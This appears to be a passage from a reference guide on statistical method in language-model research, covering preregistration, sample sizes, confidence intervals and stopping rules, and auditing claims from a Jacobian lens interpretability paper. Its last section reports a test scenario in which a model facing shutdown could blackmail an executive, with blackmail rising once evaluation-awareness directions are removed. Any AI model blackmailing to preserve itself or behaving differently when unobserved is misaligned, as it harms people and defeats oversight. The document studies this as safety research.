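| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model (95% interval) | Hacks as a share of all valid results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17, or 74% (54–88%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32, or 73% (58–84%) | 24% |

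The first eligible model after the registration was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. The 95% interval for the failure rate is 42% to almost 100% (calculated for this reference). Picking the most promising configuration on earlier models helped the imaginary researcher somewhat, but at least 60% of hacks still failed.

The food diary result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 53% threshold is loose. A model that guessed at random would reach it about 31% of the time. Hacks carried over to the next model 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% of all results that counted as hacks. Only two of the 184 valid results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for significance at 0.05. Most of these hacks were probably chance results that would also have failed on new diaries.

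The peer reviews provide better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 11 to 13% of the reviews AI-written when given ten at a time. In all three such configurations, the figure fell to zero with the next model that gave valid outputs.

Waiting for a new model without preregistering would not have been enough, since four of the six later models had at least one configuration that worked as a hack. When Thomas and colleagues created real differences by resampling the diaries, tests on the next model detected them about as often as second tests on the same model did, so the method did not noticeably reduce power.

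Thomas and colleagues discuss one drawback, the wait for a new model, which would have had a median of about ten days. They use the language model as a measuring instrument, so replacing it leaves their question unchanged. Interpretability has a larger problem because it studies the model itself, and the new test would be about that model's successor. If the successor does not mention danger more on A, the original finding may have been false, or the developer may have changed the behaviour. Running the registered prompts on both models would help to separate these explanations.

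The wait would also be longer for readouts, because the researcher needs access to the new model's activations and someone has to fit a new Jacobian lens or train a new autoencoder.

### Three registered studies from November 2026

Three interpretability papers from November 2026 show registration in practice. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) asked whether small language models form activations that predict an object's name after reading a description that omits the name. Cárdenas Piepereit froze the plan with a SHA-256 hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash proves that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but it proves the date only if an outside party has a dated copy. This plan was not in a public registry.

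The first hypothesis passed its registered test in all nine combinations of model and description type, but checks added later made the result look less solid. The evidence was weak when Cárdenas Piepereit transplanted the activation at a single position halfway through the model. The second hypothesis, which gave mixed results, had replaced the planned comparison after the group sizes were known but before the main activation measurements. The paper lists these changes, so readers can judge how much they matter.

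In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) studied whether language models compute intermediate values before writing an answer. An appendix labels every analysis with its status and outcome.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pre-registered | Thresholds and possible verdicts frozen in a dated code record before the run |
| Rule before running | An analysis added later, with its decision rule written before its own result |
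| Exploratory | Decision rule fixed in code before the data, but no frozen registration |
| Pilot | A run to choose the design, with no decision rule |

The label "preregistered" can mislead on its own. In Shalev Merin's first study of computed values, the effect was 0.118, below the registered threshold of 0.15. A second study was also preregistered, but its threshold of 0.025 was set after the first result was known. Word problems passed the new threshold but would have failed the old one.

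Shalev Merin also had to replace a test that failed a positive control because it did not detect a value the model was about to write. The replacement's threshold came from 420 simulated data sets without the effect. With that threshold fixed, the replacement passed two new positive controls and gave no false positives in 420 new simulations and one in a later set of 270. New controls were essential because the replacement had been designed with the failed control in mind.

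The main hypothesis failed in the third paper, *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), which asked whether a model that chooses between two routes also represents the one it rejects. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, read descriptions of small networks of routes and answered A or B. Sion tested whether a probe could identify the second stop on the rejected route, among six candidates, from the activation just before the answer. The probe scored a point only if it was right on both of two related networks, so guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time.

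Sion created 300 families of networks for development and another 300 for the final test. It froze the probes and opened the test results only once. To succeed, the probe had to beat four baselines, including a classifier that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice. It beat only one. On 293 test pairs, the probe scored 2.0% and that classifier scored 19.5%. The probe had also scored lower than that classifier in development, 3.0% against 15.6%, but Sion kept the registered criterion.

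The follow-up work used other data and remained exploratory. It showed that the original probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about whether Gemma represents the rejected route. An improved probe scored 69%. But the task had only two stops at that depth, one on each route, and a control that identified the chosen stop and then named the other one scored 82%. When Sion redesigned the task to block this shortcut, accuracy was 52.1%, against 50% for chance (p = 0.18). Without the registered failure and the control, the 69% could easily have been reported as the main finding.

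### When defensible analyses disagree

A registration can commit to one analysis when competent researchers could defend many. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the choice of analysis matters for circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that supposedly produce a behaviour. The behaviour studied was GPT-2 small's completion of sentences such as "Anna and Tom were in the kitchen, and Tom handed a cup to", where the answer is "Anna".

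The preregistered design varied seven choices, including the method for finding circuits, the way of disabling connections, the evaluation metric and the prompt wording. This gave 1,320 discovery runs, or cells. Scoring each one with four metrics and three size thresholds gave 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. In each statement, the program classified the behaviour as depending mainly on early, middle or late layers, and the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed.

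Two randomly chosen specifications gave different statements 73% of the time, above the registered threshold of 20%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of specifications, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28%.

| Part of the statement compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Layers and size class | 73.2% |
| Layers and size class, same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
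| Layers only | 57.3% |
| Layers only, same number of connections | 27.1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections all led to the statement "early layers, distributed", and they account for about 87% of the results with that statement (calculated for this reference). An analyst could reasonably decide that 10,000 connections, nearly a third of the model's total, are too many to count as a circuit.

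The 27% figure also offers little reassurance, because it is lowered by these huge circuits, which never disagree with others of their size. When Mahale compared the full statements from smaller circuits, with 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs of equal size disagreed. The circuits carry some information, since random circuits of matched size disagreed more often overall. The study covers one old model and one task, and a registered replication on a second model had not yet been run.

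A study could have registered any one of these specifications and confirmed "early layers" or "late layers" without breaking the rules of preregistration. Vaccaro recommends registering a set of analyses and a rule for combining them. For the invented data set, the researcher could register two word lists and an LLM judge, and require all three to show a significant difference in the same direction. Requiring agreement makes a false positive less likely than with one analysis, but also reduces power.

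### The dispute over exploratory work

Researchers and philosophers disagree about what preregistration is for and whether exploratory work needs it. Maziarz writes in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that the epistemic purpose of preregistration remains unclear after more than half a century of use. Vaccaro exempts exploratory work from registration as long as researchers label it and keep it separate from confirmatory claims. Researchers can then register a surprising result as the hypothesis of a follow-up study.

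Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, doubt that the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory tests is so important. They agree that a result cannot support a hypothesis if the argument for the hypothesis already relies on that result. But they think readers can detect this circularity from the argument itself, without knowing when the researcher thought of it.

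Rubin and Donkin describe two legitimate ways to test a hypothesis formed after seeing the data. A researcher can test it against a separate result from the same data. For example, after noticing more danger words on A, the researcher might predict that the model also recommends professional advice more often on A, and check whether it does. A researcher can also derive the hypothesis entirely from earlier knowledge, such as a developer's published rule about financial warnings, even if the result prompted the idea. Rubin and Donkin therefore call preregistration "a blunt and unnecessary tool" for detecting circularity. They claim only that some exploratory tests can be more compelling than some confirmatory ones.

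Their check would catch a danger category built from words chosen for their counts. It would not reveal the other 399 words or the 13 unsuccessful sets of prompts, because researchers can publish an argument without mentioning them. Rubin (2025) argues that concerns about inflated error rates apply to the philosophy of judging tests by how often they would mislead, and not to Karl Popper's theory-centred approach. Most exploratory claims about language models have little theory behind them. The main evidence that references to danger are more common in a model's outputs on A is that chance would rarely produce such a difference, so the number of attempts matters.

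Peikert and colleagues argue that exploratory studies benefit from registration too. In their view its purpose is to make readers more certain about how the researcher reached the result. They start from Bayes' rule, where H is the hypothesis and E is evidence in its favour:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

The important term is P(E | not H), the probability of getting favourable evidence when the hypothesis is false. In the earlier example, where one word in 20 really differs, this probability is 5% for a single test, and a hit has about a one in three chance of being real. If the researcher might have tried ten independent analyses, the probability rises to 40%, and a hit would have only a 12% chance of being real even if the ten analyses were certain to detect a real difference (calculated for this reference). Without a record of the analyses,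 readers cannot tell which figure applies.

A researcher could therefore register an exploratory plan such as "We will test all 400 words in one model and limit the false discovery rate to 10%." This fixes the size of the search without predicting which words will turn up. A systematic search over models, layers and words needs such a plan because the number of comparisons is difficult to reconstruct later, but a first look at a few outputs hardly does. Peikert and colleagues make the stronger case here, because they address the unreported attempts that Rubin and Donkin's check would miss.

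### Splitting the prompts

A simpler safeguard is to divide the prompts at random, explore one half and test the resulting hypothesis once on the held-out half. This requires no new model or registry. Sion's study and some automated pipelines for comparing texts use versions of this method. If nobody has seen the held-out outputs before the test, it is valid however the researcher arrived at the hypothesis.

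Splitting a small probe set severely reduces power. Suppose a word really appears in 60% of outputs on A and 10% on B. Fisher's exact test has about 91% power with 20 prompts per subject but only 47% with 10 (calculated for this reference). Researchers are also more likely to pick the wrong word to test when they explore only half the prompts. When prompts are easy to write, exploring all 40 and collecting new ones for the test is better. A split makes more sense when prompts are scarce, as with transcripts of real incidents.

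A held-out half shares the flaws of the original set, including any difference in wording between the prompts on A and those on B. Paraphrases of the same prompt must stay in the same half, or the test will partly repeat the exploration.

| | Held-out half | New prompts from a public draw | Next model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the researcher select lucky prompts? | Yes, by trying several splits | No | Not by testing them on that model |
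| Can a privately tuned judge still bias the result? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the judge stays the same |
| What does a success support? | A claim about prompts like the original ones | A claim about the registered pool | A claim about the new model |
| Main cost | Lower power | Building the pool | Waiting, and a change of subject |

The last column assumes that the new model is the one under study. In the experiment by Thomas and colleagues, the new model was the judge, which is why most hacks failed. A study of a new model's behaviour would also need to replace the judge, or check the existing judge against human coders on outputs from both the original and the new model.

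Researchers can easily turn the held-out half of their prompts into exploration data by testing on it more than once. For example, a researcher might get a p-value of 0.08, change the word list and test the same half again. Registering the hypothesis before opening the held-out half lets readers see whether this happened.

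## How many prompts a claim needs

The registered plan for the invented data set calls for 100 prompts per subject. Whether that is too many or too few depends on the test, the threshold and the size of the difference. (Figures below without a named source are calculations made for this reference.)

### The smallest possible p-value

With very few prompts, even a perfect result cannot be significant. Suppose "risk" appears in all five outputs on A and none of the five on B. There are 252 ways to divide ten outputs into two groups of five. Only the real division and its mirror image are this extreme, so a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/252, or about 0.008. That is below 0.05 but above the Bonferroni threshold for seven tests, which is 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

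Matched pairs have a higher minimum number of prompts. Suppose the researcher writes five questions, each with one version about A and one about B. A sign test counts how many pairs favour A. All five would point the same way by chance 2 times in 32, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

| Threshold | Minimum prompts per subject, unmatched | Minimum matched pairs |
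|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.000125 (Bonferroni for 400 words) | 9 | 14 |

These minimums assume that the word separates the subjects perfectly. A sign test excludes pairs in which both versions give the same result, so a study can have far fewer useful pairs than it appears to. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) compares two prompts on 20 flawed cases that a model should reject. One model, Claude Fable 5.1, rejected 15 with the first prompt and 18 with the second. Only five cases changed, four for the better and one for the worse, which gives a p-value of 0.38. Even if all five had improved, the p-value would have been 0.0625.

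### Prompts needed for a given difference

A power calculation finds the number of prompts that would usually detect a difference of a stated size. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true shares of outputs on A and B that contain the word, and p̄ their average. The number of prompts per subject is

n = [z_α × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where z_α depends on the threshold (1.96 for a two-sided 0.05) and z_β on the power (0.84 for 80%). If "risk" appears in 30% of outputs on A and 10% on B, then

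n = (1.96 × 0.566 + 0.84 × 0.548)² / 0.2² = 62

This is enough if "risk" is the only word tested. With a Bonferroni correction for 400 words, z_α rises to 3.84 and n to 174. With 20 prompts per subject, as in the invented data set, the test would detect this difference only about 24% of the time, even without a correction.

| True share on A and B | Prompts per subject, one planned test | Prompts per subject, 400 words |
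|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 20 | 56 |
| 30% and 10% | 62 | 174 |
| 20% and 10% | 199 | 556 |
| 15% and 10% | 686 | 1,913 |
| 12% and 10% | 3,841 | 10,709 |

The formula is an approximation. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and needs roughly 2 / (p₁ − p₂) more prompts per subject, or about 10 more in the main example.

Halving the difference a study is meant to detect more than triples the number of prompts it needs. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) was designed to detect a difference of 57% against 50%, which takes 796 observations per condition. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its 200 observations per group give 80% power to detect differences about as large as 20% against 10%, or 64% against 50%.

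Rare outcomes need the most prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting a fall in harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model. HarmBench and AdvBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, have 400 and 520 prompts, which gives them 19% and 23% power to detect such a fall.

Testing a category of words chosen in advance can take far fewer prompts than searching for individual words. Suppose each of five danger words appears in 7% of outputs about subject A and 2% of outputs about subject B, independently of the others. Detecting the difference for one particular word in a search through 400 would take about 750 prompts per subject. But about 30% of outputs about A and 10% of outputs about B would contain at least one of the five words, so a single test of the category would take only 62 prompts per subject.

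The saving in prompts depends on choosing words whose frequency differs between the subjects. Suppose "risk" appears in 30% of outputs on A and 10% on B, but the other four words each appear in 10% of outputs on both. At least one word from the category then appears in 54% of outputs on A and 41% on B. Detecting that difference takes 227 prompts per subject, nearly four times as many as testing "risk" alone. The saving is also smaller when the words tend to appear in the same outputs.

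Matching can also reduce the number of prompts needed. When two models answer the same questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing them question by question. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. In Miller's example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. That figure is too high because of an arithmetic slip. With the stated inputs, pairing cuts the variance by half, not by a third, so 727 questions would be enough. Matching prompts on A and B can help similarly, but only if the two versions of a question tend to produce similar outputs.

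### Intervals for small samples

A confidence interval shows how much a small sample leaves open. The usual interval for a share p̂ observed in n outputs is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which relies on a normal approximation. It works poorly when n is small. For 19 of 20 it runs from 85% to 105%, and for 0 of 20 it has no width at all, as if the researcher were certain that the true rate is zero. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

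[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, it gives 58% to 92% for 16 of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19 of 20.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated results from 3 to 100 questions. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also performed badly. Resampling 20 outputs that all lack a word only produces more outputs that lack it, so a bootstrap interval for 0 of 20 also has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, which the software library SciPy can calculate, or Bayesian intervals that start by treating every rate as equally likely. Exact intervals are also safe but usually wider than necessary.

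Miller, by contrast, recommends intervals based on the normal approximation. The two recommendations mostly apply to different sample sizes, since Miller's is meant for evaluations with many questions. For a probe set of a few dozen prompts, Bowyer and colleagues' advice is better. They also found that adjusting the usual interval for groups of related questions did not make it reliable in small samples.

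Finding no examples in a small sample is weak evidence that they are rare. If 14% of a model's outputs on a subject mentioned danger, a sample of 20 would still contain no mention about 5% of the time, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 of 20 goes up to 16%. Finding 0 of 400 would rule out rates above about 0.75% at the same 5% level. A set of 400 prompts can therefore put a useful upper limit on one model's rate of harmful outputs, but is far too small to show that another model has half that rate.

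A difference between two rates is less certain than either rate alone. In the comparison of 15 and 18 rejected cases, the second prompt's advantage was 15 percentage points, with an interval from −7 to +37, so the second prompt could be slightly worse than the first or much better.

The same applies when models are the unit of analysis. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models, with an interval from about −0.85 to +0.70, and rightly calls this inconclusive. More prompts per model would do little to narrow the interval, because it is based on six models.

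### Planning from pilot data

The formula for two shares assumes that every output is independent. If 200 prompts are really five paraphrases each of 40 templates, the design effect has to be included. With a design effect of 3, the 62 prompts per subject become 186. *Power analysis*, a chapter of an online guide to experiments, notes that researchers often face designs for which no ready-made formula exists. They can use a simulation instead:

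1. Run a pilot with several prompts per subject and several outputs per prompt. Estimate how much the word's rate varies from prompt to prompt.
2. Choose the smallest difference worth detecting.
3. Generate an artificial study with that difference. Draw a rate for each prompt, then use it to draw that prompt's outputs.
4. Run the planned test on the artificial study.
5. Repeat thousands of times. The share of significant results is the power.
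6. Set the difference to zero and repeat. The share of significant results should now be no more than 5%.

The pilot should be used to estimate how much results vary between prompts, but not the size of the difference. A difference that stood out in the pilot is probably exaggerated, so a study planned around it would be too small. A few prompts give only a rough estimate of the variation, so it makes sense to calculate the number of prompts needed for several plausible values. When prompts come in related groups, Miller recommends sampling whole groups to estimate the variation.

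A simulation can also show whether to add prompts or take more samples from each one. The table shows the approximate requirements for distinguishing a rate of 30% from a rate of 10%, if half of the variance lies between prompts on the same subject.

| Samples per prompt | Prompts per subject | Total outputs per subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 47 | 94 |
| 5 | 37 | 185 |
| 10 | 34 | 340 |
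| No limit | 31 | No limit |

Taking two samples per prompt instead of one reduces the number of prompts needed per subject by 15, but going from five samples to ten reduces it by only three, because extra samples do not reduce the variation between prompts. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two samples per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of samples can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

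If the total number of outputs is fixed, one output per prompt gives the most precise estimate. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) shows this for the rate at which a model solves training problems. Sampling several outputs per prompt makes more sense when prompts are scarce or hard to write.

Sampling several responses per prompt helps more when comparing two models on the same prompts than when measuring a single model. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much a utility score for responses varied across nine models and 497 prompts, with five responses per model per prompt. The prompt accounted for 44% of the variance, the model for 7%, the particular combination of prompt and model for 24%, and random variation between responses for 25%. For a single model, about 73% of the variance therefore lies between prompts, and repeated sampling can reduce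 only the other 27%. When two models answer the same prompts, the 44% cancels out, and random variation makes up about half of what remains.

A bootstrap keeps this advantage only if it resamples all the models' responses to a prompt together. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains this for a comparison of four models with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt.

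If a claim is about only one fixed prompt, the repeated samples are the independent observations, and the study still needs enough of them. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) examines studies that repeatedly ask language models to recommend brands. With five repetitions per question, a rank-sum test has only 15 to 19% power to detect a conventionally large effect. Reaching 80% power takes about 15 to 25 repetitions.

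### Two studies of sample size

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, from September 2026, reports that two language models each rationalized wrong actions in 16 of 20 cases and a third did so in 19. Twenty cases per model are too few to establish that the third model rationalizes more often than the others. If the cases are independent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.34 for 16 against 19. The Wilson intervals support the weaker claim that each model rationalizes more than half of its wrong actions, provided that the 20 cases were fairly selected.

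The paper recommends at least 100 cases per system in a replication. That is about enough if the true rates are 80% and 95%, since comparing all three pairs of models with a Bonferroni correction would then require 101 cases per model for 80% power. But if the true rates were 80% and 90%, even a single planned comparison would require 199 cases per model.

Rao and Jaggi (2026), in *BudgetBench*, also recommend at least 100 items for any comparison that supports a claim. They tested ways of shortening a long text before a language model answers questions about it. On 50 questions, the crudest method, cutting the text to about 8,000 tokens, scored 20 percentage points below using the full text, and the interval, from 7 to 34 points below, excluded zero. Retrieving relevant passages scored 7 points below the full text, with an interval from 17 below to 2 above. Judging by the width of that interval,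 100 questions would have only about 53% power to detect a true difference of 7 points, and 80% power would take about 190. A minimum of 100 is better than 20 or 50, but it doesn't replace a power calculation.

Sometimes 50 cases are enough. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied how models that read images keep track of where objects are. They copied activations from one image to another and measured how much the model's answer changed. They first used 50 pairs of images per condition and later doubled this to 100. Doubling the number changed the results significantly (p < 0.05) in 5 of the 119 conditions they could test, and chance alone would produce about 6. None of the 5 remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and the median change in the effect was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

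Doubling the sample was a useful check, but it is less conclusive than it looks from these figures. A test of 50 pairs against another 50 can easily miss a moderate change. Cui and colleagues also report that the intervals for 50 and 100 pairs overlapped in 129 of 132 conditions, but overlap is expected when the larger sample contains the smaller one. The size of the changes is more informative. When the researchers copied whole strips of the image, the effect changed by a median of about 0.01 or less. When they copied only the objects, the median change was 0.04 in one model and 0.06 in another, and the largest was 0.23. Fifty pairs were therefore enough for precise estimates in some of these experiments but not in others. All the synthetic images came from one program, so even a stable result may not hold for other kinds of images.

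### When to stop collecting data

A common recommendation is to keep collecting data until the p-value is far below 0.05, perhaps below 0.001, rather than settle for 0.02, since running more prompts is cheap. The main evidence for distrusting weaker results comes from replications in psychology, where findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those between 0.005 and 0.05.

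When studies have 80% power, only about 26% of their significant p-values fall between 0.01 and 0.05, and about 39% are below 0.001. A paper whose significant results are mostly between 0.01 and 0.05 therefore probably had low power or reported its results selectively. Among psychology papers in which more than a third of the significant p-values were above 0.01, 33% replicated, compared with 62% of the others.

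These figures are a good reason to plan larger studies. For "risk" at 30% and 10%, a threshold of 0.001 requires 135 prompts per subject instead of 62. But the figures do not show that adding prompts until the p-value is small enough makes a result reliable. The original studies with very small p-values may have had larger effects or samples, and their researchers may not have collected data this way.

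Adding data until a test is significant is called optional stopping, and it can raise the false positive rate far above 5%. If there is no real difference, testing after every observation and stopping at p < 0.05 gives a false positive within 100 observations about 37% of the time. With no limit on the number of observations, a false positive is certain eventually. A threshold of 0.001 keeps the rate below 3% over the first 100 observations, but the rate keeps rising as the researcher adds more.

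The simplest solution is to fix the number of prompts in advance and test once. A researcher who already has a p-value of 0.03 from 20 prompts per subject should plan a new test with its own sample size instead of adding to the old data.

A sequential test lets a researcher test the data several times by using a threshold stricter than 0.05 for each test. For example, the researcher can plan five equally spaced tests and stop at the first p-value of 0.0158 or less, which keeps the overall false positive rate at about 5%. This raises the maximum sample for "risk" from 62 to about 76 prompts per subject, but the study will often end early if the difference is real. The registration should state the number of tests and the maximum sample size.

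Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a more flexible method for interpretability experiments. It calculates a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average at the same time with, say, 95% probability. The researcher can look after every observation and stop at any point. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version uses the interval

average ± √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

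Here δ is the total error rate, such as 0.05. The formula gives each look a small share of that total, and the shares add up to δ however long the study runs.

This freedom makes the interval wider. After 100 observations, the interval is the average ± 0.26, while the formula for a single look, which replaces δₙ with δ, gives ± 0.14. Narrowing the confidence sequence to ± 0.10 takes 889 observations, compared with 185 for the single look. Asiaee also describes a version that adapts to the variance of the data and needed 10 to 30 times fewer observations in the paper's experiments. The reduction would be smaller for noisy results, such as whether an output contains a common word.

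Both versions protect against repeated looks, but for a claim about a whole subject, each observation must still come from a new prompt.

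## Which published findings hold up

A published finding can hold as worded, hold in a weaker form, fail, or come with too little information for anyone to judge it. No published audit seems to have applied these checks, case by case, to claims about language model outputs and readouts. The verdicts below rest on the counts that papers report and on further calculations. (All p-values and intervals without a named source are calculations made for this reference.)

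### Claims about the Jacobian lens

Some claims in Anthropic's July 2026 paper on the Jacobian lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, are based on a few transcripts that the researchers picked out, while others have much stronger support from dozens of prompts with controls.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The lens finds unspoken steps that the model uses to reach an answer | Swaps on sets of 50 and 90 two-step questions | Holds |
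| Many different tasks use the same direction for a word | 192 swaps among 16 words | Holds in a weaker form |
| Words about artificial scenarios help to prevent blackmail | 6 prompts, 30 samples each | Holds in a weaker form |
| A two-word score measures awareness of evaluation | 11 evaluations in two versions, 16 compared with ordinary use | Holds in a weaker form |
| After post-training, the Assistant's reactions appear while the model is still reading the user's message | 9, 10 and 7 prompts | Holds in a weaker form |
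| The model registers its failure to suppress a thought | 40 concepts | Cannot be judged |
| Readouts reveal objectives implanted by training | 2 specially trained models | Holds in a weaker form |
| Readouts reveal panic or deceit during audits | Selected transcripts | Cannot be judged |

### Unspoken steps and the replication on Qwen

A model has to identify the animal before it can complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the lens readouts, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers swapped the activation's components for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

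They repeated this on 50 questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. In 70% of cases (95% interval 56% to 81%), Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed to the one that fits the replacement. Random damage to the activations would rarely produce that particular answer, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

However, the direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", so the swap could change the answer without involving any intermediate step. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate word with swaps of the answer itself. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses that word to compute the answer.

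*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that Neel Nanda's team has replicated that paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. Anthropic invited the review, but the replication used another company's model. On some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate word, so the confound remains possible for those prompts. Nanda accepts that models store intermediate steps in this way but is not convinced of all the paper's finer details about how they do it.

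One broader claim is that many different computations can use the same word direction. The researchers replaced "France" with "China", for example, in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 such swaps, 76 (40%) produced the expected answer. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words worked in none of 48. Doubling the strength of the intervention raised the total number of successful swaps to 101.

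The 192 swaps also involve only 16 words, four from each of four categories, so they are far from independent. The claim holds for countries and partly for months. The paper offers two explanations for the number words. The model may process small numbers in another way, or it may represent them in directions the lens does not detect.

### The failure on GPT-2

An attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens's reported advantage over the older logit lens found the opposite on GPT-2 small. On 60 held-out prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 medium, it did so at 22 of 23 layers. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 did not change the outcome.

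This contradicts Anthropic's paper less than it seems to, because the Jacobian lens also did badly at next-token prediction there. On Sonnet 4.5, it was the worst of three lenses at matching the model's output, which the researchers consider desirable. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict that output, matched it best but was the worst of the three at finding known intermediate steps that the model left unstated. On one two-step question, the tuned lens showed the final answer, "red", from an early layer onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" before "red". A lens can therefore score better on a next-token test by skipping the step that the Jacobian lens is meant to reveal.

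Another of the GPT-2 tests is harder to dismiss. It measured how well each lens predicted tokens one to five places ahead, and the Jacobian lens did worse at every distance. This test is closer to the method's purpose, since Nanda's review attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage to its use of later tokens. But predicting a later word is different from detecting an unspoken step, and the replication attempt did not use questions with known steps.

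Both lenses included a bias term that favours common tokens. Removing it worsened the correct token's median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens, so the term had made both lenses look much better than they were. The Jacobian lens still performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so token frequency does not explain the difference between them.

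The Jacobian lens's claimed advantage over the logit lens therefore does not hold on GPT-2 when the task is to predict text. These tests cannot show whether the Jacobian lens can find unspoken steps in such a small model. A better test would start with two-step questions that GPT-2 answers correctly.

### Words about evaluation

In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readouts. The researchers collected 28 such tokens from readouts on six versions of the scenario, removed the corresponding directions from the model's activations, and sampled 30 responses per version.

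| | Unmodified model | With the 28 directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that call the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Responses that attempt blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The 180 responses come from six prompts, so they are not independent. Fisher's exact test, which assumes independence, would give a p-value of 0.0002 for the blackmail attempts. A sign test across the six prompts would give 0.03 if the rate rose on all of them, and 0.06 if it rose on five and stayed at zero on the sixth. If most of the 13 attempts came from one prompt, the result might depend on a detail of that prompt.

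The fall from 71% to 3% is much larger, but the method partly guarantees it. By definition, a lens direction makes the model more likely to say a particular word, so removing the directions for "fake", "scenario" and "testing" should reduce talk of tests regardless of what the model has recognised. The rise in blackmail is more informative because none of the 28 tokens is about blackmail.

The paper doesn't describe a comparison with removing 28 unrelated directions for this experiment. That control is needed because damage to a model's activations might make it behave worse in general. Another experiment in the paper does include a useful control. The researchers had trained a model to be more honest, and removing directions for words about ethics raised its dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25. That difference is hard to attribute to general damage.

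The researchers also studied blackmail with a different tool, a sparse autoencoder. Without intervention, 28 of 50 responses to a single prompt called the scenario a test. When the researchers suppressed one feature associated with "fake" and "fraud", 10 of 50 did. Together, the results make it likely that recognising this scenario as artificial reduces blackmail in it, but they do not show how common the effect is across evaluations.

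The researchers also built a general score for evaluation awareness from two words, "fictional" and "simulation". The score is their average log probability in the lens minus that of 100 unrelated words. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more like ordinary use, the score fell on all 11 evaluations, and the fall was significant on eight. If the rewriting had no effect, the probability of all 11 scores moving in the same direction would be 0.001. This is good evidence that the score responds to signs of artificiality, because the prompts were matched.

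It is much worse at identifying evaluations. Six of 16 evaluations scored no higher on average than ordinary Claude.ai conversations. In the later study of word buckets on Qwen, the same two words performed at or near chance on three of four benchmarks.

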